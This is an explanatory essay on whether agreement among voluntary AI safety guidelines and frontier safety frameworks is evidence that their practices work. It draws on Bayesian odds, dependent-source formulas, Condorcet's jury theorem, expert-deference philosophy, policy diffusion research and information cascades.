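# Is Convergence among AI Safety Guidelines Evidence That the Practices Work?

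## What voluntary AI guidance recommends and where it agrees

Voluntary AI guidance recommends how organisations should develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. Governments, standards bodies, companies, industry associations, universities and think tanks all issue it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares two prominent guidance documents with the European Union's binding AI Act. It reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks well over a thousand national and international AI policy initiatives, the great majority of them non-binding.

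The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote one of those two, the AI Risk Management Framework, for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI systems. The other, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can seek certification against it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy mostly for itself. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as the voluntary framework the company uses to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI. Policies of this type, in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, are called frontier safety frameworks. Think tanks also write guidance, such as the reference framework that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes for organisations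 that want to adopt AI but lack the resources to review all the other guidance first.

Voluntary AI guidance comes from non-Western countries as well as Western ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, lists China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations alongside the G7's reporting framework. The line between voluntary guidance and law is blurry. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

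These documents contain both principles and practices. A principle is a value, such as fairness or transparency. A practice is a specific action, such as testing a model before release or reporting incidents to a regulator. Others can observe what happens when an organisation carries out a practice, but they can't run a trial of a principle such as fairness.

Many AI guidance documents recommend assessing the risks, documenting the system, testing it, keeping a person in charge, and planning for incidents. Convergence here means this recurrence of the same recommendations across documents. One might take it as a sign that the practices work, because so many separate bodies would be unlikely to all recommend something useless. Judging that inference first requires knowing which recommendations recur, which depends a good deal on how one counts.

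### Counting principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the standard early count, finding 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Companies issued 19 of them, government agencies 18, research institutions nine and intergovernmental bodies eight. Professional societies, non-profits and industry alliances issued most of the rest. Twenty-seven documents addressed several groups of readers, and another 24 were for the issuer's own people, such as a company's employees. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

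Jobin and colleagues coded the content of each document, grouped the codes under eleven principles, and counted the documents in which each principle appeared. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) in 60, responsibility in 60, and privacy in 47. Because each of these five appeared in more than half of the documents, the researchers reported an emerging global convergence around them. No principle appeared in all 84, and beneficence, the duty to do good, appeared in 41, two short of a majority.

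The main reason for caution about the study's headline result is that, as Jobin and colleagues also found, issuers diverged on what each principle meant, why it mattered, which issues and actors it applied to, and how to put it into effect. Many issuers wanted AI developers and users to be more transparent, for example, but they differed on what should be disclosed. Jobin and colleagues cite seven documents for disclosing a system's limitations, four for its use of data, three for its source code and two for investments in AI. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, but if those citations are close to complete, fewer than ten call for any one of these disclosures. Issuers also favored different remedies, with data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposing audits and companies mostly suggesting technical solutions.

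That study dates from 2019, before the current generation of language models, so it is out of date as a description of today's guidance, but later comparisons have found a similar pattern. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, compared policy documents from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and found six shared principles with varying definitions. For example, all five countries wanted to hold a human responsible when an AI system causes harm, but none had settled how to determine which human, according to CSET's summary of the comparison. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) also reported persistent fragmentation despite shared concerns, this time across the instruments of supranational bodies.

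### Counting recommendations

CSET's researchers counted recommendations, which are closer to practices. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) collects them from 52 existing documents, including frameworks, voluntary standards and industry best practices, and condenses them into a single framework. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) reports that the collection contained 7,741 recommendations. The team used quantitative and qualitative methods to merge those that overlapped, which left 258 in 34 topic areas under five headings: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response.

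That works out at an average of thirty source recommendations for each harmonised one, which does not necessarily mean that many documents agree. Documents in the collection contributed about 150 recommendations each on average, so several of any thirty may come from the same document, and the average does not show how many documents support a particular item. Much of the material is also older than the current concern with AI. The topics include network security, physical security and access control, where organisations have decades of practice with ordinary software. CSET gives each recommendation an "AI score" to show where new AI guidance overlays existing practice, but the score does not measure effectiveness.

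CSET built the framework to spare organisations the work of deciphering dozens of documents, and a merged list is useful for that. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* also suggests that practitioners use the framework to prioritise the practices "most salient across existing guidance documents". An organisation that follows this advice will spend its limited budget first on whatever most documents recommend. That may be sensible for other reasons, such as that customers and regulators may expect those practices, but as a way to reduce harm it relies on inferring that practices are effective because many documents recommend them.

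Merging guidelines also creates some of the agreement it finds, because two different specific instructions can both fall under one general instruction. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a similar exercise for AI in transport systems, reduces 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act to 12 controls, each of which draws on all three sources. Fifty-three obligations on risk management become two controls, and sixteen on documentation become one. The paper presents this as deep overlap, and it may well be for an organisation that wants a single set of procedures. But when two controls cover all of risk management, it would be surprising if the three frameworks did not agree. Human oversight was somewhat harder to merge, because the Act specifies in detail how people should be able to intervene and the other two do not.

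In the 2026 follow-up, Crichton and colleagues write that recommendations from different sources often overlap and at times conflict, and that many documents give organisations high-level objectives but no steps for meeting them. They went through more than 1,200 further resources to supply the missing steps. A harmonised recommendation therefore still has to be turned into specific actions before anyone could test it.

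### Counting elements of frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are fewer and more uniform, so agreement among them is easier to examine. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models and helped originate the idea of such policies, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The December edition, like the one from March of that year, counts how many of the twelve contain each of nine elements.

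| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds (levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards) | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
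| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy over time | 12 | 12 |

METR drew up the list of nine elements in August 2024 from the policies of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For the March edition, it checked whether nine later policies had the same elements. The table therefore measures how far the contents of the first three policies recur in the later ones, many of which were modelled on Anthropic's. This method would have left out any practice that all nine later policies shared but the first three lacked.

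As with principles, the level of agreement on thresholds depends on how broadly the category is defined. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the same companies but uses a broader category, "risk tiers or equivalent", which it lists for all twelve.

The passages METR quotes to support its counts show that policies with the same element can commit companies to different things. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft, one of the nine, states that it will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI pledges to hold back a model that has reached its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are sufficiently minimised, but its leadership makes the final decision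 and may accept whatever risk remains. xAI's criteria include a test on which the model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Naver allows that "in theory" there may be cases in which a system should not be deployed. If someone showed that xAI's numerical rule had prevented harm, we would learn very little about whether OpenAI's arrangement does, even though both count towards the nine.

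Such counts also go out of date quickly. The December edition used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 the company released version 3.0, which dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, has since reached version 3.4. METR adds there that indexing a policy does not mean endorsing its contents, and the table of elements contains no claim that the elements reduce risk.

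### Three meanings of "the practice works"

People who say that a safety practice works may mean that organisations carry it out, that it achieves a measurable intermediate result, or that it reduces harm. The intermediate result is called a surrogate outcome because it stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, a study might count flaws found instead of injuries prevented.

Anthropic's protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons illustrate all three. The company put the practice into effect in May 2025, when it activated the protections for relevant models. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate ones to block content of concern. Blocked content is a surrogate outcome. It is much harder to tell whether the classifiers have made a biological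 attack less likely, because it is unclear how much the models would add to that danger without them. Anthropic reports that quick tests can no longer show that the risk is low but are not enough to show that it is high, and that additional evidence, including an extensive laboratory trial, has been ambiguous.

How widely a practice is recommended seems to be a poor guide to whether companies follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, and worst on the security of model weights. Yet weight security is among the most widely shared elements in METR's table, appearing in eleven of the twelve policies. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the study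 covered an earlier set of commitments.

Inferring a reduction in harm from a surrogate measure is no safer. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses in a system, is one of the practices that frontier developers most often describe. Finding and fixing flaws is useful, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that finding none does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The report also notes a lack of evidence about how far organisations can mitigate emerging risks in real-world conditions and how well companies keep their voluntary commitments.

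The question is mainly whether the practices prevent harm. Execution and surrogate outcomes matter because a practice can't prevent harm unless someone carries it out, and a surrogate is worth measuring to the extent that it correlates with the harm it stands for.

### How the documents could have come to agree

Guidelines could come to recommend the same practices in several ways. The bodies that issue them may have reasoned independently to the same answer, read the same studies, or written their advice to fit the same current or expected laws. One body may have adopted another's practice because the results looked good, or, without seeing any results, because the other body was respected or a competitor. Drafters may have copied text from an earlier document or filled in a common template. Each new document may also cite the previous one, until a long list of citations leads back to a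 single source. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same recommendation. For example, a company might copy a rival's clause on pre-release testing word for word after checking the rival's reasons and finding them good.

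## How much agreement should raise confidence in a practice

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each of these histories matters. The prior odds are the probability that the practice works divided by the probability that it does not, before considering who recommends it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the recommendation if the practice works divided by its probability if the practice does not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the recommendation into account.

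Suppose, for illustration, that a guidance document has a 0.8 probability of recommending a practice if it works and a 0.4 probability if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Someone who starts with even odds that the practice works should move to odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%, after reading the recommendation.

Suppose that ten independent documents all recommend the practice. Two documents are independent if, once we know whether the practice works, learning that one recommends it doesn't change the probability that the other does. The ratios then multiply, and ten ratios of 2 give 1,024, which raises the probability that the practice works to 99.9%. Even a sceptic who started at 10% would end up at 99%. If AI guidance were like this, convergence would be very strong evidence that the practice works.

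Independent documents may agree often. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two people who each answer correctly five times out of six. Their reliability alone guarantees that they give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time. So frequent agreement does not prove that anyone copied. Documents are dependent when they agree more often than the truth alone would explain.

### What copying does to the odds

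At the other extreme, nine of the ten documents copy the first. These nine would have recommended the practice whether or not it worked, so each contributes a ratio of 1. The total ratio is still 2, and the probability is still 67%.

Most drafters presumably fall in between. Suppose that each later document copies the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise judges for itself. Once the first has recommended the practice, each later document also recommends it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the practice works, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 if it does not. The ratio for each later document is about 1.04. Nine of these ratios multiply to about 1.46, and including the first document's ratio of 2 brings the total to about 2.9, which gives a probability of about 74% that the practice works. About seventeen later documents add as much evidence as one independent recommendation.

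| Chance that each later document copies the first | All ten recommend it, if it works | All ten recommend it, if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.01% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.6% | 19 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 23% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |

Copying makes unanimity more common whether or not a practice works, but the proportional increase is far greater for practices that do not. Ten independent documents would all recommend a useless practice about once in 10,000 times. With a 90% chance of copying, they would do so almost a quarter of the time. Initial confidence also matters much more when the ratio is low, and the sceptic who began at 10% would now reach only 24%.

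A document that omits the practice can be stronger evidence than one that recommends it. In the example, an independent document omits the practice with probability 0.2 if it works and 0.6 if it does not, a ratio of one to three. This ratio stays the same however common copying is, because a document that differs from the first can't have copied it. With a 90% chance of copying, the probability that the practice works is 74% if all nine later documents recommend it but 48% if one of them omits it, which is lower than before any of the documents were considered.

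In METR's comparison, three of twelve developers had no capability thresholds in their policies. A count of recommendations does not show whether those three considered thresholds and rejected them or never considered them. If the developers rejected thresholds, their policies deserve as much attention as the other nine, but if they never considered them, the omission means little.

### The effective number of sources

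Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For n sources with correlation ρ between any two, that number is n/(1+(n−1)ρ).

CSET drew its recommendations from 52 documents. If the correlation between them were 0.3, again only an illustration, they would count as about 3.2 independent sources (52/(1+51×0.3)). Doubling the collection to 104 documents would barely change this, since the formula can never give more than 1/ρ, here about 3.3.

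The formula comes from averaging. Suppose several people estimate a quantity, each with an error variance of σ². The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, the error variance for the average of n estimates rises to σ²(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula. The formula therefore assumes that the sources give numerical estimates, that their errors have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation.

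Human experts' forecasts can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which by the formula makes the thirteen equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures somewhat exaggerate the overlap in the experts' errors, because they are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasters will also agree because they are accurate.

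The formula applies to recommendations only by analogy, because a document that recommends incident reporting does not give an estimate to average with others. The average correlation between yes-or-no answers also does not determine how much a unanimous "yes" is worth. In the copying example, when each later document has an even chance of copying the first, the average correlation between the ten, given whether the practice works, is exactly 0.3. The formula therefore counts them as 2.7 sources, but their unanimous agreement has a likelihood ratio of 19, which is worth about 4.3 independent recommendations. The figure of 3.2 for CSET's collection would be no more exact, even if someone measured the correlation.

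### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical form to the idea that many heads are better than one, for groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

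The running example meets these conditions if the documents are independent. When a practice does not work, each document correctly leaves it out 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. The majority among three documents is right 65% of the time, among eleven 75%, and among 101 about 98%.

To apply the theorem, however, we need to know how everyone voted, and lists of common recommendations usually count only the votes in favour. The theorem also depends heavily on independence. Voters who have heard the same witness, or who learned the same method, will tend to be right together and wrong together, even in a secret ballot where nobody's vote can influence anybody else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a model of direct influence, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability, much as the later documents copy the first in the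 example above.

A recent study of AI models shows what happens when judges' errors are not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of a hundred human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Using the measured correlation between the models' errors and the formula above, Kohli calculated that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

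Judges with a common origin make the most similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of language model and prompt as judges to check product labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and all 21 judges together counted as about 2.6 independent votes. A judge from a new family therefore added more evidence than a new prompt for a model already on the panel. These figures are for language models and don't carry over to government agencies or standards bodies, but the same reasoning applies to lineages, groups of documents whose recommendation descends from one earlier source. It suggests that a document from outside an established lineage adds more evidence than another from within it.

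### Do followers add anything?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether a layperson who cannot follow the experts' arguments should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers seem to add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Once we know what the guru believes, a follower's agreement supports that belief only if it is more probable when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

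A less devoted follower, who adopts the guru's view 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if the rate is the same whether the view is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A body that takes four-fifths of its recommendations from an older document and drops the rest to save space is in the same position, even though it looks selective, because its selection has nothing to do with what works.

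According to Goldman, a second person's agreement can add support for a view in two ways. The second person may reach the view by a separate route, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or they may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections, and agree only after answering them.

Checking of this kind can make even borrowed agreement strong evidence. Suppose all nine later bodies take the practice from the first document, but each tests it before including it. The tests never reject a practice that works, and they catch half of those that do not. A later document then recommends the practice with probability 1 if it works and 0.5 if it does not, a ratio of 2, the same as for an independent judge. If the nine tests are independent of one another, the total ratio is again 1,024, even though every later document took the practice from the same place. So showing that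 a body borrowed a recommendation is not enough to dismiss its agreement. One also has to know whether the body would have dropped the practice if it did not work.

No purely mathematical argument can show that dependent experts are less reliable. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is a better sign of truth among experts who make up their own minds than among dependent experts. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that the proof assumes both groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under that assumption all of their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If we instead assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the result reverses. Whether the extra agreement is on useful or useless practices depends on whether the bodies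 writing the guidelines check practices well or copy each other blindly.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objects to Goldman's argument more directly. He holds that the principle behind it is not true in general and that the formal argument for the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. Non-experts may still be good at telling who is an expert. If so, the fact that many of them follow one person is some evidence that this person deserves to be followed.

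Jennifer Lackey made a related reply in 2013, which Barnett quotes and answers. Lackey distinguishes parroting a source from relying on it autonomously, which means assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing its claims with what one already believes. She argues that autonomous followers add support. In her view, parrots add none because they are irrational, so we don't need a rule against counting dependent opinions to explain why.

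Barnett defends the rule by defining dependence in terms of prediction. One opinion is completely dependent on another if, knowing the other, we could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose a student, Chad, copies a classmate's exam answer after deciding that the classmate is generally good at logic. If we did not know how Chad would judge the classmate, his copying is some evidence for the answer, because it shows that his judgement was favourable. If we already knew he would judge the classmate favourably, the copying adds nothing, and we would have just as much reason to trust the answer if Chad had missed the exam.

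The difference matters for guidance because organisations often adopt a source's recommendations wholesale. Suppose a company adopts fifty practices from NIST's framework because it judges NIST to be competent. It has made one judgement about NIST, not fifty about the practices. Its adoption gives a little support to all fifty, but we cannot learn from it which ones work. Even that support mostly disappears if the company trusts NIST only because other companies do, as in an information cascade, where each actor follows earlier ones and disregards its own information. So Coady and Lackey seem right that well-chosen deference is evidence, but a long list of organisations that defer to the same source is weak evidence about any particular practice.

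We often don't know how a document came to include a practice. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that in such cases we may assume experts form their opinions independently, until we learn otherwise, and count how many agree. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field very often get their views, directly or indirectly, from the same person or group. Goldman's answer fits AI guidance better. Many later frontier safety frameworks followed Anthropic's, for example, so independence would be a poor default assumption for them.

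### Shared evidence and shared error

Guidance bodies that never copy one another can still all be wrong for the same reason. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. Even if each person discovered the method alone, they will all give the same answer about a given chicken as long as nobody misapplies it, so we should be 90% confident in that answer whether we ask one of them or all of them. The same could happen if guidance bodies all judged a practice by a surrogate outcome, such as the number of flaws it finds. They would all make the same mistake where finding flaws does not reduce harm.

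Shared evidence has the same effect. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that jurors, and often expert panels, all see the same body of evidence, and that their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence.

The running example can include this without changing any of its probabilities for a single document. Suppose there is one study of the practice, which comes out favourable with probability 0.75 if the practice works and 0.25 if it does not. All bodies recommend the practice after a favourable study, and one in five recommends it even after an unfavourable one. A single document then still recommends the practice with probability 0.8 if it works (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) and 0.4 if it does not (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2). The first recommendation raises the probability that the practice works to 67%, as before, but the second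 raises it only to 73%. Ten raise it to 75%, and further recommendations could not raise it any higher.

The later documents raise confidence slightly, because they make it more likely that the study really was favourable. Once that is clear, only new evidence helps. If five of the ten bodies had relied on one study and five on another, and the two studies were independent and equally reliable, the same ten recommendations would give a 90% probability that the practice works. Counting documents would not distinguish these cases. The same problem affects surveys of AI experts, many of whom have read the same papers.

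Later versions of Condorcet's theorem include this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can restore independence by treating the shared evidence as given, but then voters will not be reliable in every case, because some evidence is misleading. In a revised theorem that allows for this, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the chance that it points neither way. In the example, a majority of a million bodies would be right 75% of the time, as often as the study.

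Wright observes that ten identical experts are merely checking the same evidence ten times, even if they decide separately. He argues that a group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis if its members have different skills and background knowledge, because they will raise different objections. By this reasoning, agreement about incident reporting between a security engineer, a hospital administrator and a labour inspector should count for more than agreement between three security engineers, if each person has examined the practice.

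### Recommendations that would come anyway

The calculations so far assume that a body is twice as likely to recommend a practice that works as one that doesn't. For some practices this ratio is too high. Suppose a practice costs $10,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm if it worked. A body would have reason to recommend it if it thought the practice had more than a 1% chance of working. From the recommendation, we can infer only that the body did not consider the practice almost certainly useless. A hundred such recommendations, each made independently and after careful thought, could come from a hundred experts who all doubt that the practice works.

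Reputation has a similar effect, because a body may include a practice that readers expect or whose absence would look careless. If documents recommend a practice with probability 0.8 when it works and 0.7 when it does not, each recommendation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. Ten fully independent recommendations then have a combined ratio of about 3.8. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 79% that the practice works, instead of 99.9%. If the two probabilities are equal, the combined ratio is 1 for any number of documents. A search for copied text would not detect this problem, because the documents were written independently.

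Interests can also make a favourable conclusion likely in advance. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a reader who knows that company-sponsored reports almost never reach unfavourable conclusions learns little when another one doesn't.

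Goldman is more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders find them harder to detect. A research community that competes for funding may routinely overstate its evidence, and its members will then confirm one another's claims. AI guidance shows some signs that issuers favour what suits them, such as the preference for technical solutions that Jobin and colleagues found among companies. When ten companies agree on a technical fix, their shared interests may explain the agreement as well as the merits of the fix do. A company's call for outside audits of its own models would be better evidence for audits, because the company would bear the burden of them.

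By that reasoning, the expensive elements in METR's table, such as conditions for halting development, should be the most informative. But such a condition costs a company little until something triggers it, and the company can remove it before then, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

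## Why different bodies come to recommend the same things

How much a recommendation adds to the evidence that a practice works depends on why the body made it. Political scientists have studied why governments make the choices they do since the 1960s, in research on policy diffusion, the process by which one body's policy choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. Diffusion and convergence can occur separately. Two cities may pass the same law without influencing each other, and a city may respond to its neighbour's law by not passing one itself. Most of this research concerns binding laws, so it applies to voluntary AI guidance only by analogy. But a standards body deciding what to recommend is in much the same position as a city council that can see what other councils have done.

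### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

Researchers usually distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion. One is learning, in which a government adopts a policy because it had good results elsewhere. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis had this in mind in 1932 when he described the states as laboratories that could try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Adoption through learning is some evidence that a policy works, because good results are more likely if it does.

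How much a decision to adopt a practice tells us about whether it works depends on which results the adopter looked at. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016) distinguishes success in achieving a policy's goals, in implementing it, and in winning political support. Only the first bears on whether an AI practice reduces harm. A company may adopt pre-release testing because it learns from a rival that testing is cheap and reassures investors. Governments seem to do something similar. *Who Learns from What?* (Gilardi 2010) argues that a policy's political effects are likely to matter to them at least as much as its consequences.

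When bodies compete, they react to their rivals to attract or keep customers, residents or investment. A state may cut taxes because its neighbours did. A developer might publish a safety framework because large customers expect one from every supplier, or leave out a burdensome commitment because no rival has made it. We can learn about the market from either choice, but very little about the practice. If customers chose suppliers by their safety records, however, the competitive pressure would indirectly reflect results.

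Coercion occurs when a more powerful body requires or pushes others to adopt a policy. The US federal government got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway funds. The states' agreement therefore reflects one federal decision and should be counted only once. The same applies to companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to make it easier to comply with the AI Act. If the people who wrote the Act and the Code judged well, their choice of practices is some evidence that the practices work, but each additional signature adds almost none.

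Emulation means adopting a policy because of who else has it. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, call this imitation. In their account, a learner looks at another body's action and its results, while an imitator looks at the other body itself and wants to resemble it. They compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

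According to Gilardi, as a policy becomes socially accepted, the burden of proof shifts from its advocates to its opponents. Someone drafting an AI guideline today may have to explain leaving out red-teaming, whereas those who proposed it in early guidelines had to explain why. Later recommendations should therefore count for less than early ones as evidence that the practice works.

### Why organisations grow alike

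The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a broader account of imitation in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They attributed the process by which organisations in the same field become similar, which they called institutional isomorphism, to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When an organisation's goals are ambiguous, or nobody understands well how to achieve them, it models itself on others that it considers successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

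One of their examples is a public television station that reorganised into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some divisions now duplicated each other's services. But the executives believed it would impress the companies the station dealt with.

Mimetic pressure seems likely in AI guidance because developers have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has much evidence about which practices reduce it. Normative pressure is also plausible. For example, a company writing its first frontier safety framework can use METR's list of common elements as a checklist.

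DiMaggio and Powell argued that all three pressures can operate without any evidence that the copied form makes organisations more efficient. They also expected that where copying did help an organisation, it would often be because others reward similarity. An organisation that looks like its peers finds it easier to hire staff, win contracts and appear reputable. A company could therefore honestly report that adopting a standard had worked well for it, when the benefit came from resembling other companies. Their paper is mainly theoretical, with illustrations, and does not measure how much of the similarity each pressure explains. The copied practices may still be useful, but if the pressures are strong, organisations will come to share bad practices as well as good ones, so the similarity is weak evidence of which practices are good.

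### How careful bodies can all follow a mistake

Imitation can also mislead bodies that care only about being right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, actors decide one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier actors chose, but not what they knew.

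Suppose bodies decide in turn whether to recommend a practice that has a 50% chance of working. Each body makes its own assessment, which is right 70% of the time, and then makes whichever choice is more likely to be correct. If both choices are equally likely to be correct, it tosses a coin.

The first body has nobody to follow, so it acts on its own assessment. If it recommends the practice, the second body can infer that the first one's assessment was favourable. If the second body's own assessment is also favourable, it recommends the practice too. If its assessment is unfavourable, the two assessments cancel out and it chooses at random.

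The problem starts with the third body. If the first two have both recommended the practice, the third will recommend it too, whatever its own assessment. Suppose that assessment is unfavourable. It cancels the first body's favourable one, leaving only the second body's recommendation. That recommendation may have come from a coin toss, but it is more likely to have come from a favourable assessment. The odds that the practice works are therefore about 1.3 to 1, so the third body still recommends it.

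The fourth body can work out that the third would have recommended the practice regardless of its own assessment. It therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position as the third was, so it too does so, as does every later body. This is an information cascade, and from that point on the bodies' choices no longer reveal their private information. If the first two bodies had disagreed, their assessments would have cancelled out and the third would have relied on its own.

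The first body is right with probability 0.7. If it is right, the second makes the same choice with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. They disagree with the remaining probability of 0.21, and the process then begins again with the next two bodies.

| Bodies that have decided | Cascade on the right choice | Cascade on the wrong choice | No cascade yet |
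|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Any large number | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice, however many bodies follow. A single body would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand bodies deciding in sequence do only slightly better than one. If eleven bodies had judged separately and then voted, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. In the odds calculation, an unbroken run of recommendations has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (0.595 / 0.195), whether it contains two bodies or a thousand.

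Even a long cascade can end quickly, because so little information supports it. Suppose a thousand bodies have recommended the practice, and then a public study with the same 70% accuracy comes out against it. The odds that the practice works fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, and the next body whose own assessment is unfavourable will drop the practice.

Anderson and Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters chose one of two urns at random. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were marked "a", and two-thirds of those in the other were marked "b". Six participants took turns. Each drew a ball in private, put it back, and announced a guess about which urn it was, earning $2 if correct. In 56 rounds of the main version of the experiment, the earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough for a cascade to form, and one did form in 41 of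 those rounds (73%). In some of these cascades, participants settled on the wrong urn.

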